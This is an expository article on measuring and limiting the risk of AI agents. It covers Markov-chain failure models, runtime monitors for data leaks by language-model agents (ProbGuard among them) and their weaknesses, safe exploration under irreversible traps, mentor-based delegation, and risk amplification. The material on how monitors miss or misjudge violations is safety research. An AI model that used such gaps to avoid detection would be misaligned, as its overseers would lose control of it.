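Published reports of zero failures often don't give enough information to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined examples from several developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's figure was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. In a Gemini report, the number of attempts per challenge ranged from 5 to 30. None of these numbers can be used directly as n. If a developer reports "0%" without giving the number of trials or explaining how it rounded, there may even have been some failures.

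Testers can also examine a long task by starting the agent at each stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Suppose the task has four stages and the agent fails all ten tests at each stage. How much this proves depends on what happens after a failed attempt in deployment. If the agent has to start the whole task again, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%, where an attempt is one try at one stage. If it keeps its progress, we can say the same for only 10 attempts.

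Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. Stage-by-stage tests can't check this. For example, suppose the agent finds a password in 10% of deployments that lets it pass every stage, and otherwise always fails. A fresh test of either stage of a two-stage task would then show a 10% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of passing both stages at the first try, but the true chance is 10%.

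### How an error in one transition changes the answer

Suppose everything in the office agent's table is correct except the chance of going from Strained to Unsafe, with any error balanced by the chance of staying in Strained:

| Strained to Unsafe | Mean steps to failure | Ten-step risk from Normal |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 187 | 3.5% |
| 0.10 | 110 | 6.3% |
| 0.15 | 84 | 8.6% |

All three probabilities are roughly consistent with 100 observed steps. As the probability rises across the Wilson interval from 5.5% to 17.4%, the mean time to failure falls from 172 steps to 77. The interval covers only sampling error. If whoever labeled the logs missed half of the leaks, the estimate would be about 0.05 however many runs there were.

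The fundamental matrix shows which transitions matter most. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a formula for the effect of a small change in the table. For a change that moves probability from one next state to another, it comes to

expected visits to the state × change in probability × difference in outcome between the two next states.

The office agent visits Strained ten times on average. From Strained it has an expected 76.7 steps left before failure, and from Unsafe it has none, so moving 0.01 of probability from "stay in Strained" to "go to Unsafe" changes the mean time to failure by about 10 × 0.01 × (0 − 76.7) = −7.7 steps. The agent visits Normal 100 times on average and has an expected 110 steps left from there, so moving 0.01 from "stay in Normal" to "go to Strained" changes the mean by about 100 × 0.01 × (76.7 − 110) = −33 steps. The exact change in this second case is −25 steps,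 because the formula is accurate only for small changes and 0.01 is a third of the original 0.03.

An error in the Normal row is therefore more harmful, but the engineers also have ten times as much data for that row. With 30 moves to Strained in 1,000 steps, the interval for the probability is 2.1% to 4.3%, and the mean time to failure falls from 152 steps to 81 across that interval. That range is slightly narrower than the one caused by uncertainty about Strained. If the engineers could collect more data, it would help to start some test runs in Strained.

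Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can greatly change the calculated risk if the agent stays in a state for a long time. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.1% chance of finishing safely and a 0.1% chance of failing, and otherwise carries on. It fails in half its runs. If the engineers estimated these chances as 0.15% and 0.05%, each estimate would be wrong by only 0.05 percentage points, but the calculated risk of failure would be 25% instead of 50%.

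### A transition table for data leaks

Dhodapkar and Pishori followed most of this procedure with real language-model agents. They wrote 40 office and programming tasks in four categories and had Claude Sonnet carry out each one, usually several times, in a simulated environment. This produced 357 runs totaling 2,947 steps. Fixed rules based on the tool and the sensitivity of the files labeled 85% of the steps, and another language model labeled the rest. They used 285 runs to estimate the transition table and kept 72 for testing.

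The estimates are below, with Wilson intervals in brackets:

| From | To Safe | To Mild | To Elevated | To Critical | To Violated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | .54 [.50, .58] | .32 [.28, .36] | .14 [.12, .17] | – | – |
| Mild | – | .74 [.70, .77] | .13 [.10, .16] | .00 [.00, .01] | .13 [.11, .16] |
| Elevated | – | – | .81 [.78, .84] | .12 [.09, .15] | .07 [.05, .09] |
| Critical | – | – | – | .93 [.90, .95] | .07 [.05, .10] |
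| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

Backward recursion gives the risk of a violation over five steps. From Mild, the risk is 13% within one step and 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 + 0.13 = 23.5% within two. Within three, four and five steps, it is 32.2%, 39.3% and 45.4%. An agent at Elevated or Critical has a 7% chance of a violation at every step, so the five-step risk from either level is 1 − 0.93⁵ = 30.4%. The five-step risk from Safe is 26.7%. The results for Mild and Critical differ slightly from the published ones given earlier because the table is rounded.

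Even with 2,375 recorded transitions, the risk estimates are uncertain. If the chance of going from Mild to Violated is between 0.11 and 0.16, the five-step risk from Mild is between 41% and 52%. For Critical, the range is 23% to 41%. The real uncertainty is larger because the Wilson intervals treat the steps as independent, but the steps come from repeated runs of only 40 tasks.

Dhodapkar and Pishori then built a monitor with a separate table for each category of task. Before each action, the monitor looks up the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps and raises an alarm if that chance exceeds a threshold. In the 72 test runs, it detected 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). The warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each action separately detected 52.6% of the violations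 and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs. It did little better when it was also given the three most recent actions.

### How much the table explains

These results look impressive, but violations were spread very unevenly across the four categories:

| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
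| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flags every communication and data-handling task before the agent acts would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor's detection and false-alarm rates were 94.7% and 11.8%.

The match may be even closer on the test runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori chose these runs to have about the same mix of categories and violations as the full set. The test runs would then include about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and about 20 data-handling runs, 16 with violations and 4 without. The simple rule would detect 36 of the 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms, the same as the monitor. Dhodapkar and Pishori don't publish the split by category, so this can't be confirmed.

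The task category therefore explains most of the detection rate. It doesn't explain the timing of the warnings, because the simple rule flags a task at the start and can't detect when the danger is close. An operator who wants to let the agent read files and stop it only before it sends something needs the monitor or something like it. But the comparison with the language-model judge was uneven, because the judge had no information about how often each category led to violations. A fairer test would measure how well the monitor separates safe from unsafe runs within data handling, the only category with many of both.

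Much of the difference between categories may come from the labels. Under the rules, a violation occurs when an agent has read sensitive data, has used a network tool and takes an action that can't be undone. The content of an email doesn't affect the label, so an agent that reads a client's messages and sends an appropriate reply can be labeled the same way as one that forwards the client's records to a stranger. This may be why all 100 communication runs contained a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the labels may exaggerate the violation rate.

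The two technical categories have too few violations to estimate the risk precisely. The reported risk is below 5% from any state, but the 67 debugging runs contained only two violations. The Wilson interval for the share of debugging runs with a violation is 0.8% to 10%.

There are also signs that the chain describes the agents poorly. The statistical test mentioned earlier rejected the Markov property. The model's 75.3% accuracy in predicting the next level is weak evidence in its favor, because the most likely next level in every row of the table is the current one, so always predicting "no change" would presumably do as well. Dhodapkar and Pishori also don't check whether runs with a predicted risk of, say, 46% led to a violation about 46% of the time. Without that check, the monitor's probabilities are better treated as scores for ranking danger.

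The claim that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation depends on the model having no safe ending, but 171 of the 357 recorded runs ended without a violation. The five-step risk has the same weakness because it assumes that the agent will take five more steps, and many agents would have finished before then.

### Learned chains with a guarantee

*ProbGuard* (revised in 2026) also warns of danger using a Markov chain learned from recorded runs, but its states are combinations of predicates, statements that are either true or false. For a household robot, the predicates might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for at least ten minutes". A state is unsafe if the stove is on and the agent has been away that long. In one example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability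 of that change is 17%. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

The method specifies how many runs to record so that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, the calculated probability of staying safe is within a chosen margin ε of the true one. The proof first uses a standard inequality to limit the error in each transition probability, given the number of observations. It then shows that the error in the final answer is at most B times the largest of these errors, where the conditioning number B measures how sensitive the chain is to them. To guarantee a final error below ε, every transition probability must be accurate to within ε/B, so the number of observations needed grows with B².

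In the household tasks, B ranged from 1 to 481. When B is 481, a margin of 10 percentage points requires every transition probability to be accurate to within about 0.02 points. The guarantee would require between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs. The researchers used 30 per task, so the guarantee does not apply to the models they tested. For driving, B was between 10 million and 100 million, because a car's state rarely changes from one tenth of a second to the next. They therefore switched to unsmoothed frequencies and a weaker guarantee that covers only the property they wanted to monitor. The weaker guarantee would require 185 to 1,016 runs, but they again used 30.

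Even with enough runs, the guarantee assumes that the agent behaves as a Markov chain over the chosen states, the modeller has correctly listed the possible transitions, and the recorded runs represent later use. *ProbGuard* acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover errors from badly chosen predicates. A margin of 10 percentage points is also too wide for rare disasters, since the true risk could be as high as 10% when the calculated risk is zero.

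The researchers tested the monitor on the Apollo self-driving system in a simulator. Some traffic laws set a deadline, such as stopping within 10 seconds of a yellow light, so they added a countdown to the state. The monitor gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios, but how early it did so depended on the threshold:

| Warn if the chance of staying safe is below | Warning time across scenarios | Safe runs with a false alarm |
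|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that raised an alarm in every safe run. At settings with no false alarms, the warning came less than a second before the violation in three of the seven scenarios, hardly enough time for a human driver to react.

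In the household tests, a language model (GPT-4o mini) controlled a simulated robot. The monitor could either stop the robot or add a warning to the model's prompt that named the safety rule and the predicted danger:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
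| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept task completion at 80.4% of its original level. They did better on both measures than stopping the robot at the 50% threshold. Stopping it at the 90% threshold almost eliminated unsafe behaviour, but the robot finished only about one task in ten.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the Markov chain. The researchers didn't compare the warnings with a fixed reminder of the safety rule at every step, which would need no model and might work nearly as well. Each task also had its own chain, learned from 30 earlier runs of that task. Since about 40% of unmonitored runs were unsafe, the robot would typically have had around a dozen accidents per task before the monitor was ready.

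## Learning the dynamics when a mistake cannot be undone

Engineers who estimate a transition table from recorded runs need some runs in which something went wrong. Such failures are acceptable in a simulated kitchen, but an agent working in the real world can enter an absorbing unsafe state only once, and it cannot leave to use what it learned there. It therefore has to learn which transitions to avoid without trying them.

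### Ergodicity, restarts and traps

Most reinforcement learning algorithms try every action often enough to see what happens. The proofs that they work usually assume that the MDP is ergodic, which means that the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. In such an environment, according to Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". An absorbing unsafe state breaks the assumption because no policy leads out of it. (*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* uses the word differently, for a process whose average over many runs equals its long-run average within a single run.)

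Other proofs assume that the agent restarts from a safe state after every episode. A less obvious way to set aside irreversible mistakes is to compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. An agent that has wrecked its only car then counts as successful if it acts as well as it can without one.

The usual measure of learning is regret, the expected reward of a reference policy minus that of the agent. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example with two actions to show why no algorithm can guarantee this in general. In one environment, action a earns 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. Kosoy calls the bad state a trap because entering it makes regret grow in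 proportion to the length of the run.

An office agent would face the same problem if it had to send a confidential report to one of two mailing lists, A and B. One reaches only colleagues and the other reaches the public, and nothing the agent can observe shows which is which. If it chooses A with probability q, the chance of a leak is 1 − q if A is the internal list and q if A is the public one. For any q, at least one of these is 50% or more. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An untried action could lead to either, so the agent can't safely try it but can't ignore it either.

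Exploring less and less over time is only a partial solution. If the agent takes a random action with probability 1/t at step t, it never stops exploring, and it will eventually enter any trap that stays within reach. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the probabilities add up to a finite total, as with the falling hazards discussed earlier. The agent may then never enter a trap, but it may also stop exploring before it finds the best action.

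### Why an agent that must become optimal destroys itself

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves more generally that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will almost certainly end up destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. The class in this paper contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including environments that change over time. The requirement is weak in one respect, since an agent in a trap can satisfy it by doing as well as possible there.

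Suppose the agent has jumped off a roof ten times without much reward. Some computable environment is consistent with everything it has seen, but gives maximum reward forever after an eleventh jump. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent must eventually jump again. The same argument applies after any number of jumps and to any other plan, so the agent must try every plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least some fixed probability of destroying the agent, its destruction is eventually certain, as it is for any agent that faces such a risk with no safe end state.

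The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have that ability. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly maximum reward forever. A slightly weaker version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

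An agent can pursue reward without this guarantee, which is the source of the danger. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible environment, updates these probabilities as it learns, and can conclude that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In one example from the same paper, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward is only about 1%, and the agent does better to stop trying. It may miss something good as a result, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding an irreversible mistake.

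### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore only if it can probably get back. They start from a belief that assigns a probability to each MDP the agent might be in. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random time, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ. A list of forbidden states would not be enough, because the same state and action can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent uses them.

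Averaging the transition probabilities over the possible MDPs is also not enough. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that a door will lock permanently behind it. In the averaged model, each attempt to open the door has a 50% chance of succeeding, so a robot that planned with the averages would expect to get out after a few tries. But if the door does lock, every attempt will fail, so the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

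Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists at all is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Moldovan and Abbeel instead calculate a lower limit on the chance of return. They use the average probabilities but subtract a penalty for uncertainty. If a move either always works or never works, and the agent believes with probability p that it works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. For the door, this is 0.5. The calculated chance v of getting home from behind the door then satisfies

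v = 0.5 + 0.5v − 0.5,

which gives v = 0, although the true chance is 50%. The robot would therefore stay out of the room, which is overcautious but safe. Moldovan and Abbeel found that in practice their penalty was about twice as large as necessary. With half the penalty, the equation for the door gives exactly 50%.

The agent can then solve two ordinary problems in turn, first finding the best return policy and then using a linear programme to find the exploration policy from which it learns the most within the safety limit.

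They tested this on a simulated rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the fall in the entropy (total uncertainty) of its map:

| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
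|---:|---:|---:|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover required to have a 98% chance of return, calculated from the average probabilities, did equally badly, which confirms that the penalty for uncertainty matters.

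The 98% applies to each plan separately, not to the whole expedition. The rover makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as home, so each plan can use the full 2% risk allowance again. If fifty successive plans each used it, the chance of still being able to return to the original starting point could fall to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To limit the risk for the whole mission, an operator would have to make all the plans share one allowance.

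The method also needs a belief about which states resemble each other, because otherwise the agent can't learn anything about a state before visiting it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends this idea with an agent that starts from a few states known to be safe, uses a statistical model of similarity to certify neighbouring ones, and moves only to certified states it can return from. This gives similar guarantees with less computation, but only if actions have predictable results. A successor, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), proves that this kind of exploration ends after a limited number of steps and leaves the agent with a nearly optimal policy. The limit grows in proportion to the number of states and to the number of nearby measurements needed to certify each one.

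### Handing risky choices to an advisor

The office agent can't work out which mailing list is internal, but a colleague may know. Kosoy lets the agent delegate a step to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis specifies a transition table and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have at least a small probability ε of taking the best long-term action.

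The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, since the advisor avoids traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent also removes hypotheses that have become very unlikely, because even these could force it to delegate. This creates a small risk, since a removed hypothesis could be the true one.

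For the mailing lists, one delegation is enough. If the advisor sends the report to A, A must be the internal list. In general, the agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so each delegation can be expected to provide at least a minimum amount of information. With N equally likely hypotheses, the agent can gain at most ln N of information, which limits the number of delegations. If the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 16 times longer, the limit on delegations only doubles. The limit on total regret becomes 8 times larger, so the limit on regret per step falls by half.

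Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, called Mentee, that considers every computable environment rather than a finite list of hypotheses. It asks a mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from watching. It too has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero. Mentee eventually predicts accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor, and it chooses whichever policy it expects to earn the most reward, so in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor.

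An approximate version of Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid world where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. But Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe, because when it acts on its own it may generalise wrongly and walk into a trap the mentor would have avoided.

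### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Both methods require the agent to update its beliefs about whole environments, which is rarely practical. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between situations instead. The agent tries to maximise its probability of surviving all T steps, which is the product of μₜ over those steps, where μₜ is 1 minus the hazard at step t.

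Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and the aim is for it to approach zero as the horizon grows. The usual aim, a small average regret per step, would be too weak. An agent could add a total of √T to the hazards over T steps. The average increase would be only 1% per step over 10,000 steps and 0.1% over a million, but the agent's chance of survival would still approach zero.

The main assumption is "local generalization". If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

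|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Using the mentor's advice from x′ in situation x therefore changes the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help at a vanishing rate can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. An agent that asks 100 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. With L = 1, each wrong action can add an average of 0.000025 to the hazard. About half the guesses are wrong, so the hazard over the million steps totals about 12.4, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e⁻¹²·⁴,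 or 4 in a million.

Such cases cannot arise if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent can then use a standard learning algorithm called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. Before taking the action Hedge selects, the agent checks whether the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation. If it finds no such situation within a set distance, it asks the mentor.

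The proof shows that Hedge limits how many wrong actions the agent takes and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is close to the mentor's. The agent also asks a limited number of questions, because it eventually has an example near almost every situation it meets.

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP without restarts. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can, even with infinitely many states. Regret compares the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same state but then follows a separate path. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, every later step adds to the agent's regret. The proof splits regret into the part due to being in worse states than the mentor and the part due to taking worse actions in those states. Over T steps, the total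 is at most T + 1 times the agent's total excess risk in the catastrophe problem. Since that excess risk approaches zero as T grows, so does regret per step.

The convergence can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of steps where the agent asks a question falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, the limit after a million steps is 3% for n = 1 but 53% for n = 10, and for n = 10 it would take 10²² steps to reach 10%. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

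### What each method needs from outside

None of these methods escapes the two-action problem without some outside source of safety or information:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic learning | Restarts | Low average regret, but allows failures during learning |
| Exploring where return is likely | A correct belief about possible transitions | A minimum chance of return for each plan |
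| Delegation | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and an advisor who avoids traps | Nearly optimal reward with few delegations |
| Mentee | A mentor, and beliefs that include the true environment and the mentor's policy | At least the mentor's reward in the long run |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations | A mentor, a known class of policies and a measure of similarity | Nearly the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |

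An agent has no experience of traps, so its beliefs about them are the hardest to justify, even though they matter most. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that assigns no probability to whether it is in a safe or a risky world, and chooses the action with the best worst case. It did at least as well as ordinary Bayesian agents in risky worlds, but its regret was much higher in relatively safe ones because it kept guarding against dangers that weren't there. Whether to use this approach therefore depends partly on how much harm a trap would do.

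Similarity is also difficult to measure. Two email addresses that differ by one letter may belong to a colleague and a competitor, so an agent that compared them by spelling would treat a new situation as a familiar one. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent only needs to know how far a situation is from earlier ones, not the right way to describe it, but their proof requires it to calculate these distances perfectly. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

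### When the mentor is wrong or unavailable

The mentor an agent asks for help may be wrong, and an agent with no regret can be very unsafe if its mentor is. For example, if the mentor would probably cause a catastrophe within 1,000 steps, an agent that is just as likely to do so has no regret. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". Their limits on regret also show how quickly an agent with an imperfect mentor could become unsafe.

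Cohen and colleagues say that the mentor should suit the task, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. The mentor could also be an older AI system that is safe but not very capable, since Mentee can learn to outperform it. They add that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. That is a reason to have mentors act instead of vetoing the agent's proposals. Kosoy argues that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, and that people already have it for any task they can do themselves. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so an advisor may be the easiest way to pass it on. This argument is weaker for tasks that no person can do.

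Later work requires less of the mentor. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent plans for bad outcomes when it is uncertain. Since this discourages exploration, a mentor shows it what else it could do. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives novelty a negative value and allows several mentors. The mentors need to know only one safe action, not every dangerous one, and they intervene less and less often. The paper also gives rates of convergence, whereas the proof for an earlier pessimistic agent showed only that its performance eventually approaches that of a single mentor.

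A mentor may also be unavailable, too expensive or too slow. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations but may behave unpredictably elsewhere, and it experiments only when it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. Abstaining works for an office agent that can leave an email unsent, but it is less useful for a car on a motorway, where doing nothing can cause a crash.

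## Modelling risky states that make the agent's next actions riskier

An agent can often undo a mistake, but until it does, the mistake may make a worse one more likely. When the office agent opens a confidential file it doesn't need, nothing has leaked yet, and the agent may clear the text a few steps later. While the text remains, 20% of the agent's actions are risky instead of 3%. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, named this kind of feedback.

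The paper hypothesises that, over a long interaction, an agent's actions can move the system into risky states, and that being in those states can make the agent more likely to act riskily. It models this as an MDP and reports an experiment inspired by traffic monitoring in which this amplification occurred. It calls for safety tests that account for how an agent's behaviour depends on the state.

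### The two parts of the feedback

Let R be the set of risky states, and let r(s) be the share of risky actions that the policy chooses in state s. One way to write the two hypotheses is

P(next state in R | s, risky action) > P(next state in R | s, cautious action), for s outside R

r(s′) > r(s), for s′ in R and s outside R.

In the office example, R contains only Strained. A risky action in Normal always leads to Strained and a cautious one never does, while r is 20% in Strained and 3% in Normal. Amplification requires both the inequality for transitions, which describes the environment, and the inequality for r, which describes the agent. An agent that becomes careless late at night satisfies only the inequality for r, because its risky actions don't affect the time of day.

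The Strained state would be dangerous even if the agent behaved the same way in every state, because the agent can leak confidential text only while it holds some. A hazard that rises after the start of a run therefore does not by itself show amplification.

The value of r can rise without the agent malfunctioning. Jarne Ornia and colleagues showed that a perfectly rational agent may start gambling when its budget is low, and a lost gamble lowers the budget further.

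### What amplification does to the office agent

To see how much amplification matters, we can compare the office agent with one that acts riskily 3% of the time in both Normal and Strained. Half of those actions cause a leak, so the chance of going from Strained to Unsafe is 0.015 instead of 0.10. If the chance of returning to Normal stays at 0.20, the chance of remaining in Strained is 0.785.

| Risky actions in Strained | Ten-step risk from Normal | 100-step risk from Normal | Mean steps to failure |
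|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 1.1% | 16% | 544 |
| 20% | 6.3% | 60% | 110 |

Both agents enter Strained after an average of 33 steps in Normal, but they differ in how often a stay in Strained ends in a leak. With amplification, the agent moves from Strained to Unsafe with probability 0.10 and to Normal with probability 0.20, so one stay in three ends in a leak. Without amplification, the probability of moving to Unsafe is 0.015, so about 7% of stays (0.015/0.215) end in a leak. On average, the agent with amplification lasts for three stays and the agent without it lasts for about 14.

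The comparison slightly understates the effect, because an agent that took more cautious actions in Strained would also clear away confidential text more often. Its chance of returning to Normal would be 0.97 × 0.25 = 0.2425, and its mean time to failure would be 639 steps.

### How amplification stays hidden

Suppose engineers run many ten-step trials, all starting in Normal, and record only whether each one ended in a leak. About 6.3% do. If the engineers assume a constant hazard, they estimate it at 0.65% per step and predict that 48% of agents will fail within 100 steps, with a mean time to failure of 154 steps. The true figures are 60% and 110 steps.

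The full chain's transition probabilities stay constant. The error comes from merging Normal and Strained into one state, as the supervisor did by seeing only that the agent was "working". Nearly all agents are in Normal early in a run, so a short trial mostly measures their safest period. Fifty-step trials would give a much better estimate. About 36% of them end in a leak, and a constant hazard fitted to that figure predicts 59% failure in 100 steps.

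The same error occurs without amplification. The agent that acts riskily 3% of the time in every state fails in 1.1% of ten-step trials. Engineers who assume a constant hazard would then predict an 11% chance of failure in 100 steps, but the true figure is 16%. They can tell from a bad prediction based on short trials that they merged states they should have kept apart, but not why those states differ.

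Averaging the agent's risky-action rate across states can hide amplification, even if the engineers keep the states separate in the model. Over its lifetime, the office agent takes an average of 3 risky actions in 100 steps in Normal and 2 in 10 steps in Strained. Its overall rate is 5 in 110, or 4.5%, which is only a little worse than the 3% rate in Normal. If the engineers used 4.5% for both states, they would calculate a mean time to failure of 260 steps instead of the actual 110.

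They need to estimate the share of risky actions separately for each state, and short trials that start in Normal provide little data on Strained. An agent spends an average of only 0.63 steps in Strained during its first ten steps, so 20 ten-step trials contain about 13 steps there. This is another reason to start some test runs in Strained.

Even then, a higher share of risky actions in the Strained state could have another cause. Difficult tasks may both lead agents into risky states and provoke risky actions, without the states and actions affecting each other. Separating these explanations using ordinary logs is a statistical problem, but an experiment can avoid that problem by giving the same agent the same task with different histories.

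### Language models that see their own errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes after 15 turns.

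Accuracy per turn fell as the runs continued. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just old mistakes carried forward. To test whether it came from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

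With an error-free history, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Sinha and colleagues found such a loss, and accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history. They call this further loss self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy from length, but their size didn't reduce self-conditioning. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning occurs because language models learn to produce a likely continuation of the text before them, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

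Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Training may have optimized them for task success rather than plausible continuations, or removing their earlier reasoning from the conversation may have helped.

That result may not extend to harder problems. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested reasoning models on competition mathematics with errors in the context that an external signal marked as wrong. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 66% to 25%, while Nemotron-32B's fell only from 84% to 77%. Telling a model that an earlier attempt is wrong evidently doesn't always stop that attempt from lowering its accuracy.

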